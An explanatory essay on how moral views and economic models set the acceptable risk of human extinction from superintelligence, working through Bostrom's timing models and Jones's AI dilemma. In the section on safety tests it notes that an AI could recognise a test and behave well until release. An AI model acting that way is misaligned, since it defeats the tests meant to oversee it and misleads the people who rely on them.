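# Individual and collective welfare in decisions to risk human extinction for a far better future

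## The choice, and three questions about who counts

A few technologies could make human lives far longer and better, but could also cause human extinction. Most recent work is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Its advocates hope it will cure ageing and every disease, while some researchers think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Moral philosophers and welfare economists ask how large a chance of extinction the benefits could justify. Their answers range from almost none to well over one half. Even if they agreed on every fact about the technology, they could still disagree about the acceptable risk, because they differ over whose welfare matters and how to weigh it.

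In its simplest form, the choice is whether to use a technology that gives everyone alive a very long and good life with probability 1 − *x*, but kills everyone with probability *x*, so that nobody survives to have descendants. The *acceptable risk* is the highest *x* at which a given view still favours going ahead. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares 40 remaining years of life without the technology to about 1,400 with it, but smaller numbers are easier to follow by hand.

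In an invented world of eight people, seven have 45 years left to live and the eighth, who is younger, has 80. The technology would either give each of them 100 more years or kill them all. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. A year in good health contains more welfare than a year in constant pain, but in this example every year contains the same amount. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If *x* is 50 per cent, each person can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50 years, so the older seven each gain five years in expectation and the youngest loses 30. For someone thinking only of their own lifespan, the highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of their remaining years without the technology to their remaining years if it works. This is 55 per cent for each of the seven and 20 per cent for the eighth.

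What the eight should accept together depends on three moral questions, which people tend to confuse when they use the words "individualist" and "collectivist". An individualist judges the risk by its effects on the lives of particular people, usually those now alive. A collectivist judges it by its effects on some larger whole, which may be the total welfare of everyone who ever lives or humanity as something of value in itself. A person can care about either of these without caring about the other.

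### Who counts

A person-affecting view holds that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, a slogan given in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, 2009). In the models of extinction risk discussed here, "someone" means someone alive now. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of possible people, whether or not they will exist anyway. Discussing the philosopher Jan Narveson, Parfit stated the impersonal principle as "We ought to increase happiness" and the person-affecting principle as "It is better to do what affects people for the better." If a couple could have a child who would be happy, an impersonal view can count the child's happiness as a reason in favour, while this person-affecting view counts only the effects on the parents and other living people.

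The best-known impersonal view is the total view. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) defines it as the view that the goodness of an outcome, so far as welfare goes, is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, also lists other impersonal views, including the average view, which ranks populations by their average welfare, and critical-level views, which count only welfare above some baseline.

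Suppose that the eight, if they survive, will have 1,000 descendants, who will each live 80 years without the technology and 100 with it. Everyone's years then total 80,395 without the technology and 100,800 if it succeeds. On the total view, the acceptable risk of extinction is only about 20 per cent, because extinction would prevent the descendants from ever living, while success would merely lengthen their lives. If success also made room for 2,000 descendants, the acceptable risk would rise to 60 per cent. Counting possible people can therefore make a decision-maker more cautious or bolder, depending on how much larger or better the technology would make the future.

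A person-affecting view differs from a selfish one, although people often confuse the two. The online essay *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* contrasts a selfish 55-year-old, for whom a coin flip between millennia of bliss and death may make sense, with an altruist who finds the same flip abhorrent because it risks quadrillions of future lives. Someone with a person-affecting view differs from both. They give the 55-year-old's remaining years no more weight than those of a child on another continent, and leave out only people who may never exist. Selfish members of the eight would name 55 or 20 per cent, depending on their age, while a person-affecting sum over all eight gives a single figure of just over 50 per cent.

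Living people also care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a slower timetable than self-interest would suggest, and that some people have preferences about future generations. A person-affecting view that counts what living people want for the world, as well as how long and how well they live, could imply a different *x* from one that counts only their years.

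### How interests combine

Economists write the rule for combining people's interests as a social welfare function. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* represents each possible outcome as a list of numbers, one for each person's lifetime well-being, and the function ranks these lists. A utilitarian function adds up the numbers. A prioritarian function adds them up after transforming each one with a curve that rises more and more slowly, so that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose two people have welfare of 0 and 100 in one outcome and 36 each in another. A utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome, because its total is 100 rather than 72. A prioritarian who uses square roots prefers the equal one, because its square roots add up to 12 rather than 10.

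Both rules are forms of aggregation, which means they combine different people's gains and losses into one value, so that many gains can outweigh one person's loss. Adding up the gains and losses of the eight people makes a coin flip barely worth taking, because the youngest loses 30 expected years while the other seven gain 35 in total.

Contractualists object to this step. They hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle permitting it, and they compare people's claims one at a time. One simple way to do that is to choose the option that minimises the largest loss to any one person. At a risk of 50 per cent, the youngest would lose 30 expected years by building, and nobody would lose more than five by refusing, so refusing is the better option under this rule. The highest acceptable risk falls to 37.5 per cent, where the youngest would lose 17.5 years by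 building and each of the others would lose 17.5 by refusing.

If all eight had been the same age, adding and comparing would have given the same answer. They differ here only because the stakes are unequal, as they are between the old and the young in any real population. The calculation also uses each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. If one instead judges *ex post*, by how people actually fare, each person loses all their remaining years in a catastrophe, and the good odds beforehand do not offset that loss.

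### Whether humanity matters beyond its members

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives. But if it survives, others will outlive them. He describes two reasons why that might matter. Survival allows many more flourishing lives, which is the reason on the total view, and humanity is itself worth conserving. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts the same two reasons, one to maximise the number of happy lives and the other to respond fittingly to humanity's "final value", the value it has for its own sake. Fanciullo explains Frick's idea by likening humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone can want to preserve a cathedral without thinking that the world should contain as many cathedrals as possible.

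This second reason depends on what has to survive. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that writers on extinction don't clearly agree on what "humanity" means, and that what counts as humanity depends partly on what one values about it. Mogensen suggests that someone who wants to conserve humanity will probably look for minds and bodies like ours, and may not count radically alien descendants as its survival. For such a person, a technology could succeed in giving everyone a long and happy existence and still destroy what they wanted to keep.

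Suppose the eight agree that humanity's survival is worth 1,000 years of life, in addition to their own years, and that success would preserve it. Their acceptable risk then drops from about 51 per cent to 22.5 per cent, even though they count no descendants.

| View | Who counts | How interests combine | Does humanity matter in itself? | Acceptable risk for the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting sum | People alive now | Added up | No | 51% |
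| Contractualist comparison | People alive now | Person by person | No | 37.5% |
| Total view, 1,000 descendants with or without the technology | Everyone who ever lives | Added up | No | 20% |
| Total view, 2,000 descendants if the technology works | Everyone who ever lives | Added up | No | 60% |
| Person-affecting sum plus humanity's own value | People alive now | Added up | Yes | 22.5% |

Hardly any view in the table is individualist or collectivist on every question. The person-affecting sum is individualist about who counts, but it allows other people's gains to outweigh one person's loss. The total view is collectivist in that it considers the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but it gives humanity no value apart from the lives of its members. On the view in the last row, creating extra happy people has no value, but extinction is still worse than the deaths it involves.

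### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction here means the death of all humans with no descendants. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, a usage that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. A pandemic that killed everyone would be both. Greaves gives examples of existential catastrophes that leave people alive: an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the whole world, or a nuclear war reduces the survivors to subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns.

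The wider term, existential risk, carries moral assumptions. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that defining it by the value lost assumes a utilitarian and longtermist ethics (longtermism is, roughly, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now). Greaves concedes part of the point. One natural definition includes any event about as bad as premature extinction, and she grants that such events are very bad only if extinction is very bad, which some philosophers deny.

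In the gamble, *x* is the probability of extinction alone. A permanent tyranny would need a separate probability, and it would be terrible on a person-affecting view too, since living people would suffer under it. A person-affecting sum gives extinction no special weight. Bostrom remarks that his risk figure could equally represent the expected fraction of the population that a launch kills. So for the eight people, a one-in-eight chance that everybody dies counts the same as the certain death of one of them picked by lot. On the total view, the chance of everybody dying is much worse, because seven survivors can have descendants.

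### Building now, building later, never building

So far we have compared building now with never building. Most real disputes also involve a third option, building later, when the technology may be safer. Suppose ten years of safety work would cut the risk from 50 to 10 per cent. If the eight wait, each lives those ten years and can then expect 90 more, for a total of 100. Each can expect 50 years if they build now, and 45 or 80 if they never build, so all eight should prefer to wait. Even a sound argument that building now is better than never building does not show that it is better than waiting.

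Waiting does little harm in this example because none of the eight dies within the decade. If one of the older seven had only five years left, waiting would give her those five years, while building now would give her an expected 50. Many people are in her position. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. On an impersonal view those deaths matter too, but people born later can still enjoy the benefits, so the case for patience is much stronger. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be best on that view if they made existential catastrophe less likely. For that reason Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the 2026 paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of him. Bostrom presents the paper as an analysis from one perspective and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

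Bostrom also worries that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban. He adds that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to delay the launch. Conversely, a proposal that looks like a permanent ban may be meant as a delay. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI. Yet Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If he is right, a proof that never building it is a mistake would not refute their position.

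### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Psychologists use "individualism" and "collectivism" differently, to describe how far people, or whole cultures, put personal goals ahead of those of the family or group. People from either kind of culture, or with either personal tendency, may hold a person-affecting view or the total view, so findings about these traits are not findings about moral positions.

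A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. In the eight-person world, for example, doubling the number of descendants after success tripled the risk that the total view would accept. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Deciding whether to believe the assumptions takes philosophical argument, which involves working out what else they imply and asking whether anyone could accept those implications.

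Surveys and experiments record what people believe. A good survey could check Cremer and Kemp's claim that the dominant approach to existential risk does not represent the values of most human beings, but it could not establish whether most human beings are right. The conduct of AI developers and governments is a weak guide to what they value, since a company that thinks the risk of building AI is far too high may still build it because it expects a rival to do so first.

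## What people alive today stand to gain or lose

Bostrom argues that humanity, in deciding whether to build superintelligence, is like a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death that day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Likewise, nobody alive today is safe without superintelligence, because ageing and disease will kill most of them within a few decades. Opponents of building it sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, but someone who plays roulette is safe until they pick up the gun, and they risk their life for almost nothing.

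Whether the patient should accept surgery depends on the odds of success, on how much longer and better life would be afterwards, and on whether a more skilful surgeon may soon arrive. Bostrom puts numbers on each. In his main models, he uses one average person to represent everyone alive now, which leaves out the differences between old and young and any priority for the worse off. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a computer simulation.

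### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes people have 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes they have 1,400 years, which is what they could expect if medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the current rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.

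When the yearly chance of dying stays constant at *m*, average remaining life is 1/*m*, so a one-in-40 chance of dying each year means 40 years. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀ to the average person. Launching now is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, because with probability *x* everyone dies at once and gets nothing. Launching is better if

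(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life is equally good before and after, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. Someone who wants only to maximise expected years of life should therefore take any gamble with a better than one-in-35 chance of success. If later life is twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises to 98.6 per cent.

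The acceptable risk is much lower if the potential gain is smaller. If superintelligence cured some diseases but did not stop ageing, people might have 60 years left rather than 40. The acceptable risk would then be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

### Impatience and diminishing returns

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as this year. Many people care less about the distant future, even when they are sure to be there. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate, typically 3 per cent, which has the same mathematical effect as an extra 3 per cent chance of dying each year. Remaining life is then worth 1/(m + 0.03) instead of 1/m. The 40 years shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, so the acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Doubling the quality of later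 life raises it to 72 per cent.

The 44 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that a person's annual risk of death stays the same throughout life, but most deaths come late in life. If everyone had exactly 40 more years, those years would be worth about 23 years after discounting, rather than 18, and the acceptable risk would be about 28 per cent.

People may also value each extra year less the more years they already expect. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a standard utility function from economics, u(y) = y^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where *y* is the number of years after adjusting for discounting and quality. If γ is zero, every year counts equally, and the higher γ is, the faster the value of extra years falls. Studies in health economics find that people's choices fit an exponent (1−γ) of about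 0.65 to 0.85, and he takes 0.74 as his central case, which makes γ 0.26. A doubled lifespan is then worth only 1.67 times as much, so a person would accept at most a 40 per cent risk of death to get it. At the same γ, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times.

| Remaining years without and with superintelligence | Quality of later life | Discount rate | Curvature (γ) | Acceptable risk |
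|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 1,400 | Same | None | 0 | 97% |
| 40 and 1,400 | Same | None | 0.26 | 93% |
| 40 and 1,400 | Same | 3% | 0 | 44% |
| 40 and 1,400 | Double | 3% | 0 | 72% |
| 40 and 1,400 | Double | 3% | 0.26 | 61% |
| 40 and 60 | Same | None | 0 | 33% |
| 40 and 60 | Same | 3% | 0 | 15% |

Discounting matters far more here than diminishing returns. But the health studies covered only ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value a ninth century of life.

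### How long to wait

A patient who expects surgery to become safer may do better to postpone it. In the timing model, p₀ is the risk of extinction if humanity launches today, and safety research shrinks that risk at a steady rate *r*, so that it is p₀e^(−rt) after *t* years. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Without discounting or quality differences, launching after *t* years gives the average person an expected

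E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years of life. The first term is the life they can expect before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p₀(m₀ + r)e^(−rt) = m₀ − m₁

and solving for *t* gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

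If this is zero or negative, it is best to launch immediately. Otherwise it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6 per cent when safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points. But each person would also have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with an 81 per cent chance of success. This lowers their chance of living to see a successful launch by about two percentage points, so they gain nothing by waiting longer.

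The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50 per cent and eight months for 20 per cent, both of which match Bostrom's published table. One cell in the table looks like a misprint. For an initial risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, it lists 14.3 years, the same as the cell beside it, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

| Risk removed each year | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
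|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and progress in reducing it is slow but not zero. With an initial risk of 99 per cent and progress of 0.1 per cent a year, for example, the best wait is 58 years. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast, and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify one.

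Discounting usually lengthens the best wait, because it reduces the weight given to distant rewards but barely reduces the weight given to dying soon. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and progress is 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years. If progress is only 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait becomes 142 years, which is longer than anyone alive now can expect to live.

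If life after the launch is much better, however, impatient people want to reach it sooner. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if later life is no better than life now. If later life is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. Even if later life would be infinitely good, waiting can still be best because it improves the odds of reaching it. At a 3 per cent discount rate and 10 per cent progress, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above 34 per cent, no matter how good later life would be.

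Adding diminishing returns generally lengthens the wait a little, partly because the utility curve starts from zero today and is extremely steep there, which makes it worth enjoying a couple of years before taking the risk. With later life twice as good, a 3 per cent discount rate, an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 1.9 years. The risk falls only to 49.9 per cent in that time, so the delay has almost nothing to do with safety. Someone who also counted the decades they had already lived would have much less reason to wait.

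### Pausing once the technology exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but his argument doesn't depend on how it differs from superintelligence. The second phase is a deliberate pause between building the system and releasing it. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In his scenarios, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on.

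These rates roughly halve the risk in the first 1.3 years. If AGI already existed and launching it carried a 50 per cent risk, the best pause under the slower schedule would be 1.3 years, after which launching would carry a risk of about 26 per cent. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years appear repeatedly in his results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. They therefore give little independent evidence about how long a real pause should last.

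He also asks whether it would be better to reach AGI sooner. In one scenario AGI is 20 years away, the initial risk is 50 per cent, and research removes 5 per cent of it each year until AGI arrives. If nobody can bring AGI forward, the best plan is to pause for 11 months when it arrives and launch almost 21 years from now, at a risk of about 10 per cent. If the decision-maker can have AGI immediately, the best plan is to take it and launch after 1.3 years, at a risk of about 26 per cent. In this model, the benefits of avoiding two decades of ordinary deaths and reaching a better life sooner outweigh the extra 16 percentage points of extinction risk.

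The last model adds safety tests. When AGI arrives, the decision-maker does not know whether the risk of extinction is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and thinks each equally likely. They run a test each time research has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system's chance of failing a test equals its current chance of causing extinction. By the first test, the average estimated risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass would lower it to 24 per cent, and a fail would raise it to 64. With these tests, a policy that responds to the results is better than a launch date fixed in advance.

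Bostrom compares such policies to the best fixed pauses. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly. The gains in expected utility are all below 4 per cent, partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. But he also assumes that dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones, which would not hold for an AI that could recognise a test and behave well until its release.

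He sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is best to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. But he says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, because nobody controls the timing and attempts to change it can backfire. Pausing too early might make people less willing to pause when it mattered. A ban with an exemption for national security might push the work into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, making later progress more sudden and more dangerous. He is fairly favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

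Bostrom states even his central claim more firmly in the PDF of the paper than in the version he posted online. In the PDF, he calls it "clear" that people alive now would live longer on average if someone developed superintelligence reasonably soon, but in the online version he calls this "plausible".

### Self-interest and shuffled deaths

An openly self-interested version of the argument was already circulating online in 2023. Its proponent wanted to balance caution against recklessness so that AGI would arrive as late as possible while still saving their own life and the lives of people close to them. Someone with 40 years left would want as much safety research as could be done in that time, and would object only to a pause that lasted beyond their lifetime. Many people of similar age would agree, since they would mostly survive or die together, but the old and the young would still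 disagree about when AGI should arrive.

Even a purely self-interested person might reject the plan. If AGI is coming soon anyway, they may improve their own chances more by making it safer than by hurrying it. Cryonics, which means freezing the body after death in the hope of reviving it later, would also let them wait longer if it had a good chance of working.

In the online essay *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that we should accept even a substantial risk of extinction if the alternative is to stop AI entirely. In his view, extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He notes that we already impose small risks of death on others when we drive to work, and he believes people alive now would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. People who would live in a future without AGI might refuse that trade, but he points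 out that the smallest change to history would replace them with different people, so there is no fixed group to ask.

Decker doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, and the comparison with driving doesn't settle it, because a driver exposes only a few people to a tiny risk. He also holds that death is a matter of complete indifference to the person who has died, since they no longer experience anything. But if people lose little by dying early, they also gain little from immortality. He could reply that living people want to go on living, but then they have just as much reason to mind dying 40 years early. Bostrom avoids this problem, since in his models a failed launch is bad because people lose those 40 years.

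### How much depends on the assumptions

Under the timing formula, with an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to infinity shortens the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. Some critics think that the 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, and they expect that a million or a billion years would make it best to launch at once in all but extreme cases, which is not what the formula shows. A shorter lifespan would change the wait more. If success gave people 100 years, the best wait would be about 14 years, and if it gave them 60 it would be more than 19.

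A deeper objection is that extra years may eventually stop adding value to a life. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, years beyond about 70 add little, so people alive today would gain much less from superintelligence and the best launch date is significantly later. He replies that people doubt the value of extreme old age because they associate it with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That shows that very old people value the time they have left, but we can't infer from it what they would risk for another thousand years.

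The models also leave out permanent tyranny, which could make people's lives worse than no life at all. If people had to endure 1,400 years of tyranny, each as bad as a present year is good, each percentage point of tyranny risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk. Under the go-or-never rule, a 25 per cent chance of such tyranny would reduce the acceptable risk of extinction from 97 to 47 per cent.

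Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom treats this possibility as a variation on his main results and thinks it would justify a considerably later launch. In one scenario, AGI is available now at an initial risk of 50 per cent. If mortality before launch fell to the level expected afterwards, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate were also 1.5 instead of 3 per cent. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and its likelihood matters a great deal to the choice between launching now and never launching. If people had a 10 per cent chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence, the acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 87 per cent, and with a 50 per cent chance it would fall to 49 per cent.

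The best time to launch also depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody knows. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, someone who expects progress of 1 per cent a year should launch today, while someone who expects 10 per cent should wait 9.4 years. Launching today gives the average person 700 expected years. If progress would have been 10 per cent, waiting would have given them 910, so they lose 210 by launching at once. If progress is 1 per cent, waiting the full 9.4 years gives them 612, which is 88 fewer than launching today. They can reduce that loss by launching as soon as they notice how slow progress is, but nobody can undo a failed launch. People who are unsure about the rate of progress therefore have a reason to begin by waiting.

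Perhaps the most important assumption in the timing model is that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which comes from treating 40 years of remaining life as a constant one-in-40 yearly risk. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The real rate is so much lower because most people now alive are far from old age. The model therefore greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. If we use the real death rate and let it rise slowly as today's population ages, the best wait at 10 per cent progress grows from eight months to roughly ten years if the initial risk is 20 per cent, and from nine years to about 17 if it is 50 per cent. That weakens the finding that only short delays are usually worthwhile, even for someone who considers nothing except the lifespans of people alive today.

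### What life-years leave out

One critic of the paper objected that its models include only the length and quality of people's lives, while ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. A real patient can weigh surgery against everything they care about, but the critic added that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences and gives the decision to a utilitarian planner.

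Bostrom replied that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it. He agreed that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but said that concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and that most people already don't understand how most technology works. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk, which he has left for later.

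That last answer is unsatisfactory because the people who want the world to continue are alive now. If someone valued humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, their acceptable risk in the go-or-never model would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation with a one-in-30 chance of winning 1,400-year lives should have risked humanity's existence for it, and that if even a few had done so, we would almost certainly not be here. Bostrom thinks that the person-affecting view may form part of a more plausible view, or hold some seats in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories share the decision, but he does not claim that it is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. On that defence, the models show what the person-affecting view would recommend by itself, before it is weighed against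 other theories.

It is hard to say how much people care about what happens after they die. Sceptics point to falling birth rates and to how much more people do for their families than for distant descendants. But even mild concern makes a large difference to the timing. Suppose that, to make humanity's survival more likely, people would give up a tenth of the life expectancy they could gain by launching at the best time for themselves. In the original timing model, with an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 per cent.

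## What economic models of total welfare would accept

Bostrom's models measure people's potential gains in years of life. Economists more often measure them in consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses in a year. They usually give the decision to an imaginary planner who wants to maximize the total welfare of everyone. In the best-known of these models, this planner makes exactly the same choice as someone who cares only about their own life.

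### When to switch the AI off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow very fast but might end the world in any year that it runs. Jones is an economist at Stanford, and a journal published the paper in 2024. His planner chooses *T*, the number of years to run the AI. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where *g* is the yearly growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year for ever. If each of *N* people gets welfare u(c) a year, and the planner discounts later years at a rate ρ, the expected total is

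e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption by the fraction *g*. This adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly welfare, where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. It also adds a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c). Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule

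v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at around $10 million. This means, for example, that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, or $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. It doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for $10 million. A 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000. Jones takes average US consumption to be about $40,000, which makes a year of life worth roughly six years of consumption.

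Suppose the AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. Running the AI for another year then gains each person 0.1 years' consumption against an expected loss of 0.06, so it is worth doing. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. The planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

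How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log(c) when γ is 1. Bostrom applied the same family of curves to years of life, with γ at 0.26, but economists mostly use values of 1 or more for consumption. Jones assigns death a welfare of zero and sets the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

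| Curvature (γ) | Years the planner runs the AI | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, g/δ is only five. A year of life is worth more than that, so the planner never starts, whatever the curvature of utility. At half that yearly risk, a planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

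Jones says he made up both risk figures as illustrations, and the sudden stop at 2 per cent is sensitive to the value placed on a year of life. In a later paper he puts US consumption per person at $56,000, so a year of life valued at $250,000 is worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. The planner would then choose to run the AI, and with log utility would run it for about five years, at a total risk of 10 per cent.

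Jones's model also assumes that the economy grows only while the AI is running. Houlden, in an online extension of *The AI Dilemma*, lets it grow by 2 per cent a year whenever the AI is off. With utility very close to logarithmic and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, this reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from 31 per cent to 14.

### Why infinite wealth justifies so little risk

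With a curvature of 2, a year at today's average consumption has a welfare of 6 on Jones's scale. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Economists call such a utility function bounded. Log utility is unbounded. Ten times today's consumption gives a welfare of 8.3, and welfare rises without limit as consumption grows, though more and more slowly.

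In a second model, Jones works out what the ceiling implies for a singularity, which he defines as growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite. The planner now makes a single choice, either to adopt AI permanently at a one-off risk of extinction or never to adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The planner discounts future welfare at 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births.

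At a curvature of 2, infinite consumption would raise yearly welfare from 6 to 7, a gain of one-seventh of the maximum. After discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 per cent. At a curvature of 3, people today already have twelve-thirteenths of the maximum welfare, and ordinary growth would provide two-thirds of the rest, so the acceptable risk is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6 per cent.

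If utility is unbounded, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes utility has a curvature above 1. But disliking the conclusion is not evidence about how much good vast wealth could do.

### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it halves yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

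| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

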